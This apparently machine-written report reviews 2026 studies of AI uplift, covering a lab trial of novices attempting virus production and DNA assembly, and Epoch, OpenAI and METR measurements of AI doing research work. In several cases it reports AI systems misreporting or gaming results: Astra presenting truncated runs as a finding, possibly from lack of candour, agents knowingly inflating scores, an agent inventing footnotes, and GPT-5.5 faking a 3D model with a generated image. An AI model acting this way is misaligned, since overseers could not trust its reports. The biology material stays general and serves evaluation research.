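The trial was too small to reliably detect even a near doubling in the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the internet group's rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

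The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely.

Most people who predicted the result had expected more success. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted a success rate of 27% with the models and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw each other's forecasts. They had overestimated the unaided novices as well as the models. Part of their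 mistake was therefore to underestimate how hard the tasks were, and no benchmark score for a model could have corrected that.

Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress, which matters because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached every step except the last one in DNA assembly. But the steps come in sequence, so anyone who reaches the fifth has also passed the first four, and a small early lead can persist through all the later comparisons. Leading at 21 of the 22 steps is therefore weaker evidence than leading in 21 independent comparisons.

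People who managed one of the two harder core tasks were more likely to manage the other. If success at DNA assembly and virus production had been unrelated, about four people in the trial would have done both, but nine did. Some of this difference comes from the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, most of whom probably failed at both. The numbers are small, but they suggest that watching somebody do one piece of laboratory work gives some indication of how they will do on another, which nobody has shown for the written questions.

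### Bad advice and unpractised hands

A simple explanation for the gap between the test and the trial is that models can't do the manual part of laboratory work. If that fully explained the gap, novices with a model should do very well on tasks that involve no manual work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial of such tasks, in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

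The bottom of that interval nearly equals the top of the range for a typical task at the bench. The two ratios measure different things, and the trials used different tasks and people. But novices probably did get much more help on written tests than in the laboratory.

On the written tasks, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes failed to ask for the right thing or ignored a good answer. Hong and colleagues suspect that this also happened in the laboratory. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical terms and included the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant or what to ask next, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

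The best evidence on this comes from the records of the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on DNA assembly because its first step, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to be in the bench work.

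However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked.

| | Original count | After reading the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
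| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Therefore, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 31 would probably have failed even with a workable plan. The 29 people who had a workable plan may also have been more capable, so their 41% success rate might not apply to everyone.

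The reanalysis shows how easily a test can mislead researchers about which skill is lacking. The intermediate measure suggested that the problem was manual skill because it gave credit for ordering the right pieces along with others. As with SpatialBench-Long, the researchers could find the actual problem only by reading the records.

This is also awkward for the written tests, because models that beat virologists at troubleshooting gave wrong advice about a problem that involved no manual work. Part of the reason seems to be how people asked their questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't.

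A written test could detect this weakness. Researchers could give a model the muddled messages that novices actually sent and score it on whether it asks for the missing information. A good colleague does this all the time, but well-written expert questions give a model no occasion to do it.

Some of the difficulty still lay in manual technique and in recognizing things by sight. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the look of healthy cells may be easier to show than to describe, which is Collins's point about ostensive knowledge. Models can accept photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. It is unclear whether doing so would have helped, because people who uploaded more images, or used the models more in general, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.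 People who were stuck may have asked more questions, which could have hidden a benefit.

Using the models also lowered the AI group's opinion of how useful they were between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the internet group, which had no models, became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Whether tacit knowledge still stops novices

People who study biological weapons have argued for years about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against them. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers and concluded that the main barrier was access to knowledge, not technology. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and that assessments of AI risk leave this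 out. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* likewise describes the move from design to physical testing as a point where projects get stuck.

Others think this barrier is weaker than it looks or is wearing away. Before the current debate about chatbots, Revill and Jefferson argued that communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, say that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. The Belfer Center goes further and says that language models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

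The two sides are often talking about different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Carrying out a whole procedure reliably and spotting common problems each take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. On their account, expert judgement is hard for a novice to acquire, but someone could do harm without much of it. They and four co-authors drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so the estimates are informed, but they are not measurements. They also work at SecureBio, which helped to create the virology test and has an interest in how people interpret it.

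The trial gives Jia and colleagues some support on the basic skills. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive and growing, with no teacher and no AI. Biologists usually learn this from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues say the success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, which is a little odd because they had assumed 53% when calculating how many people to recruit. Their assumptions were much further off for the other two core tasks. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would manage DNA assembly and 42% virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Keeping cells alive, the task that seems to depend most on touch and sight, went roughly as planned, while a task that begins with a puzzle on a screen went far worse.

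But most novices did not complete the whole sequence, with or without help, and the trial was easier in several ways than work elsewhere would be. The team had already built and stocked the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and the novices did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Mid-2025 models could not reliably help a student choose the right materials, so they give little support to the Belfer Center's claim about decades of experience. The claim may fit later models better, but someone would have to test that at the bench.

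The trial also had the wrong participants for studying research collaboration. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* makes a similar objection about risk, arguing that help for experts matters more and comes first. An experienced biologist already has the manual skills, asks precise questions and can often tell when an answer is wrong. A model that was of little use to Active Site's novices might therefore be valuable in a working laboratory, and neither the virology questions nor this trial would show it. A trial with experts would be harder to run. One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial points out in METR (2026) that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

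The same researcher puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. The trial's slowness is a larger problem, because it took four people more than a year of dedicated work and companies launched four leading models during the weeks it ran. A written test can be ready on the day a model appears. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the written tests correctly. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials might find with better models.

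## AI doing the everyday work of research groups

Active Site's participants were novices, but in 2026 several organisations studied AI in the work of people who already know their field. Epoch AI graded models on tasks its staff do regularly, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the jobs its researchers gave them, and METR compared how quickly people worked with an older and a newer model.

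### Forty comments on one article

Epoch's tests grew out of an experiment in February 2026, when Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to hand over part of his job to AI. Ho was dissatisfied with benchmarks. Models had soon matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts, but the effect on the economy remained small. Ho blamed the need for automatic scoring, which favours clean tasks with definite answers. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he instead chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each with an AI agent, and considered whether he would use the result.

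He would not have used any of them. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the page's predictions were far from those of the official version. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into Epoch's newsletter software and then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

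For the remaining task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. Ho gave it the survey questions, the results and Epoch's earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims that Ho could find no basis for. He gave about forty comments over two rounds, each a sentence or two long. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

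These agents are now old, so how Ho corrected them is more interesting than how badly they did. He could put each of his forty comments into words only after seeing a draft. He had not known beforehand which of his preferences Claude would miss, and Claude did not know which features of the earlier articles mattered. This is another case of mismatched salience. As with the laser builders, some of the missing knowledge passed between them through questions and corrections. Other faults, such as leaving out some of the survey's questions, had nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

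Over a year, it matters a great deal whether the next article needs the same forty comments. Suppose that Ho commissioned 50 articles. If the model kept nothing from one to the next, he would have to write 2,000 comments. If each article needed 20% fewer comments than the last, the total would be about

40 / (1 − 0.8) = 200

A test on a single article gives the same result in both cases. Ho thought Claude lacked context about how he likes to write, and expected future systems to overcome this partly by learning continually from use. Even so, he gave only a 5% chance that AI would write such an article to his satisfaction by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

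Scientists who use AI in their research also have to check it closely. OpenAI published case studies of scientists working with GPT-5, now an older model, and reported that it could invent citations or produce plausible but false proofs and mechanisms. It sometimes missed subtleties of the field, and it could follow an unproductive line of reasoning until somebody corrected it. Its performance could also depend on warm-up problems, so a scientist who knew which easier problem to pose first might get more from it. This skill of the scientist's may be as hard to write down as any of the skills the model lacks. OpenAI chose the cases to illustrate where GPT-5 had been useful, so they cannot show how often it is useful.

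### Epoch's regular work as a test

Ho's experiment rested on one person's opinion of three tasks. In October, Kelly Hong and colleagues at Epoch expanded it into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

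A rubric listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work these two models produced if a person had submitted it.

As with partial credit on PaperBench, a model that averages 65% can still be far from able to do the job. Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the chance of meeting all 20 is about 1 in 5,500 (0.65²⁰). The chance rises to 36% if the probability is 95%, and to 82% if it is 99%. Real requirements are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several, but the general pattern should hold. A model can improve for a long time without producing anything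 a group could use as it stands, and then become useful quite suddenly.

Something like this happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. This was a sensible use of the result, but it makes the remaining scores look worse, because a test that drops each task once a model can do it will always contain only tasks that models fail.

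Models also had less help than a real new employee, who can show a colleague a rough draft and be told it includes too much. Ho passed on his preferences through such conversations. Epoch's test excludes them, so it shows how far a newcomer can get with written material and finished examples alone.

In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph cluttered with too much information to communicate clearly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The model could study what the designers had published, but not what they had considered and left out. The designer had presumably learned Epoch's taste by working there, so the comparison is between a low-context worker and a high-context one. A talented designer from elsewhere might also have needed a round of comments.

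### When 22% of the runs gave no answer

The October test included a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model could produce. A model that reasons before it answers can reach such a limit before giving an answer, and 22% of the runs returned none. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

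An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that Astra was comparing two models. The first thinks at length and gets 90% of its answers right, but runs out of tokens on 39% of its attempts. The second is quicker and gets 65% right, and runs out on only 5%. On average, 22% of the attempts are blank. If blanks count as wrong answers, the scores are

0.61 × 0.90 ≈ 55% and 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 62%

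The weaker model comes out ahead. Anybody who planned the full experiment from this pilot would start with the ranking upside down.

Astra made two mistakes, and choosing the wrong budget was the smaller one. People who evaluate models learn roughly how large a budget each model needs, and a colleague could have told Astra, so this is relational tacit knowledge at most. Researchers run pilots partly to catch errors like this before the full experiment, so a person could easily have made the same choice.

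The interpretation was worse. An experienced experimenter who loses a fifth of the data first suspects the equipment. Checkhov distrusted a low reading from the sapphire until he had ruled out the clamp and the thread, because he knew how often they caused one. Astra could have quickly checked whether the blank runs had stopped exactly at the limit, then repeated a few with a larger budget. If the repeated runs had produced answers, that would have shown the original budget was too small.

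This check is easy to write down as a rule, and Astra would probably have followed it. But Astra already had the fact it needed, because it had set the limit itself, much as the agents in the astronomy example had read about the distance correction. It did not connect that fact to the result. The missing skill seems to be a sense of what normal data look like, which researchers use to recognize when to stop and check. A general instruction to investigate anything surprising would not supply this sense, because someone who does not find 22% surprising has no reason to investigate.

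Astra may instead have noticed the problem and preferred to report a finding. Owen and Bye found that the agents in InnovationEval knew their repeated runs would inflate their scores. The pilot's final report would look much the same whether or not Astra had noticed, so a grader would need the record of its reasoning to tell whether it lacked judgement or candour. Also, if the experiment had aimed to find out what models can do at a fixed cost, failure to answer within the budget would have been a good result.

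The graders caught the error because they understood how such experiments work. A program that checked only for a completed pilot, a table of results and a stated finding might have passed the attempt. One error in one attempt doesn't show how often Astra would do this, but a colleague who knows about it can look for it next time.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

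This is a large gap for two models that roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, a record at the time. The October results were the other way round.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
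| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Someone choosing between the two leading models for a job at Epoch would have learned almost nothing from their benchmark scores. In October the models performed the same at work despite different scores on the index, and in November their performance at work differed even though their index scores did not.

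The index is still of some use, since it may distinguish strong models from weak ones while failing to rank those at the top. Height similarly helps predict who could play professional basketball but is a poor guide to which professional is best, because all of them are tall. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled in October even on well-defined tasks.

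Luck may account for some of the November gap. Suppose that Epoch used 11 tasks again, and that the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would then be

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points

so a gap of 17 would be a little over two standard errors. This is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at Epoch's work, but the true difference could easily be half as large, or half as large again.

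Hong's descriptions of what went wrong are more useful to a prospective colleague than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness could be serious over a year, because an apprentice has to recognise that the expert's version is better to learn from it.

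Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. This fits METR's distinction between low-context and high-context workers. The models may have lacked knowledge of how Epoch does such analyses and what it has got wrong before. But Epoch may also expect more care from its employees, in which case a better model could meet the employee standard without learning anything about Epoch.

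*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace slow hand grading with an AI judge on a benchmark of digital work such as floor plans and 3D models. The judge opened each piece of work in the proper software, inspected it as a client would and decided whether to accept it. The team set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted far too much of the work of two newer models.

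A threshold tuned on obvious failures may not work on failures that look polished. For instance, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model looked different. A client who planned to use the 3D model would soon notice the difference. As AI systems get better at producing work that looks right, graders need more of the skill they are testing for.

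### The jobs OpenAI's researchers handed over

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report OpenAI published in November 2026, draws on ordinary use of the company's agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

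The 46% combines two things that are hard to establish. Somebody or something has to decide whether the agent finished the task unaided. In everyday work there is usually no answer key, and a researcher who never returns to a task may have been satisfied or may have given up. Suppose that agents really complete 40% of their tasks, and that the method of judging recognises 90% of the successes but mistakes 20% of the failures for successes. It would then report

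0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48%

The other difficulty is that the two to four hours of human time must also be an estimate, since nobody times a person on a task that an agent has done. METR found that experts' estimates for its tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more. If OpenAI's estimates are similarly inaccurate, some of these tasks would take a person one hour and others a full day.

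The choice of tasks has an even greater effect. Researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over that kind of work. In a February 2026 update on its productivity trials, METR (2026) said that some developers had begun using AI agents for different tasks, ones suited to AI's strengths. If OpenAI's researchers did the same, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose they delegated only the two types of work Udinmwen mentions, monitoring and inference code. The agents would complete 38.5% of the tasks if a quarter were monitoring, and 52% if half were.

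The bias can also run the other way. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate may stay flat or fall. A change in the overall rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the mix of tasks changed. A partial check is to compare the overall rate in March with the lowest October rate for any type of task. If that lowest rate was 25%, no mix of the October rates could produce the 23% recorded in March. The agents must then have improved at something, unless the tasks within each type had become easier. A doubling in seven months probably reflects a good deal of real progress.

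The high score for monitoring also calls for some caution, because it may not measure the seemingly tacit skill of spotting trouble in a training run. If three-quarters of the checks found nothing wrong, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. To know whether the agents had the skill, OpenAI's researchers would need to look separately at the runs that went wrong. The low score for inference code is ambiguous too, because the work may depend on undocumented features of OpenAI's own systems or may just be difficult programming.

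A record of delegated work is least informative about the skills that researchers already know their agents lack, because they do the work that needs those skills themselves. If one researcher delegates everything and another delegates only what she is sure an agent can do, the second will have the higher success rate even with the same agent. The 46% therefore partly measures how well OpenAI's staff judge their agents. They probably learned to do this as people do with human colleagues, by working with them and seeing what goes wrong.

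Outsiders who examine such records still face these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Records of real work may be the best evidence of what a year with an AI system is like, but the companies that have them have strong reasons not to publish them.

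### Giving everyone the same task

A trial can remove the effect of delegation by fixing the task in advance. METR had reason to want this because its earlier design, in which developers did some of their own tasks with AI and some without, had problems. According to the February update, the follow-up study was probably missing data on the heaviest users of AI, and a trial that loses the people who benefit most tends to underestimate the benefit. METR thought the data were missing mainly because developers now expected so much help from AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

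In the pilot that METR published on November 30, nobody had to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone then tried to make the same program run faster. The program was a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, and each participant had eight hours of active working time. The roughly 4.4 hours in which people with Fable 5 matched eight hours' work with Opus 4.6 amount to a speed-up of

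8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Random assignment makes it much less likely that one group did better because its members were more enthusiastic about AI or had picked easier work. The comparison is also practical, since research groups today are more likely to be deciding whether to switch models than whether to use AI at all.

The final programs may have differed in quality by much less than the 1.8-fold saving in time suggests. If the Opus 4.6 users had made nearly all their progress by the fifth hour, even a small advantage in quality would translate into several hours saved. The 1.8-fold figure also counts only active working time, so the speed-up in calendar days could be larger or smaller. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note, which goes through less review than its full research.

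The task was unusually convenient because a program's running time is easy to measure and a participant can see at once whether a change has helped. In a July 2026 discussion of evidence on AI research, METR (2026) warned that agents may find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier. The same could be true of people working with agents. Spending a day making one script faster also does not require a pair to decide whether the script is worth running.

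People in such a trial also compensate for the model's weaknesses. If Fable 5 proposes a foolish change, an experienced programmer rejects it and loses only a minute, so the weakness hardly affects the result. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the two can do together, but it makes the trial a poor way to find out which skill the model lacks or what would happen if it worked unsupervised.

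Another drawback of fixing the task is that people with better tools choose different work. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and argues that the three can differ greatly. For example, suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week writing and 4 hours making charts, and AI makes charts ten times faster but does not help with writing. Her old week's work now takes 36.4 hours, an uplift of only 1.1. Because charts now take so little time, she starts to spend 20 hours on each activity. Without AI, the new week's work would take 20 + 200 = 220 hours, an uplift of 5.5. The gain in value probably lies between the two, because she would not have spent 200 hours making those charts without AI.

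People's own estimates do not show which figure is right. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that the AI tools of early 2026 had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect was that large.

### Grades, records and trials compared

The three methods detect different things when an AI system lacks a skill that nobody has written down.

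| Method | Does the result change when the skill is missing? | Does it show which skill? | Does it forecast a year of joint work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grading, as at Epoch | Yes, if the graders have the skill and the task requires it | Often, especially if the graders can read the AI system's records | Untested, and each task allows only one attempt without help |
| Records of delegated work, as at OpenAI | Only if people still delegate work that needs the skill | It shows which kind of work fails, but rarely why | The setting is right, but the tasks change as people learn what to delegate |
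| Uplift trials, as at METR | Only if the person cannot easily make up for it | Hardly at all | It measures joint work, but for eight hours on one task |

Hand grading is clearly the best of the three methods for diagnosis. The graders who caught the token budget fault could explain it in a sentence, whereas a manager who sees only a score of 25% on inference code has to guess what went wrong. The other two methods are better at showing how much a weakness matters. A grader may mark down a cluttered chart that a colleague could fix in two minutes, and an uplift trial would correctly show that the problem is minor.

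A group could combine them by noting what researchers had to correct each time they delegated work. The notes would show which mistakes were common and whether an assistant repeated them after someone pointed them out. They would also distinguish Ho's 2,000 comments from his 200. They would still leave out work that nobody was willing to delegate, so the group would occasionally have to hand over a task that it expected the AI system to fail.

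Forecasting is harder because the work changes as AI improves. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a February 2026 article by the Epoch researcher Ho, proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is a US database of occupations and their tasks. The article explains why progress on a fixed list of tasks can mislead. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by thinking up questions in advance. If a model became better at this than they are, the difficult part would become understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions on the spot, as Collins did when he asked Barish about power recycling. Ho thinks forecasters who equate a job with its present tasks will expect automation too soon.

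A direct check would compare an AI system's grades with the work that researchers trust it with months later. Epoch has reported one such case so far, the basic charts that its staff now partly leave to AI.
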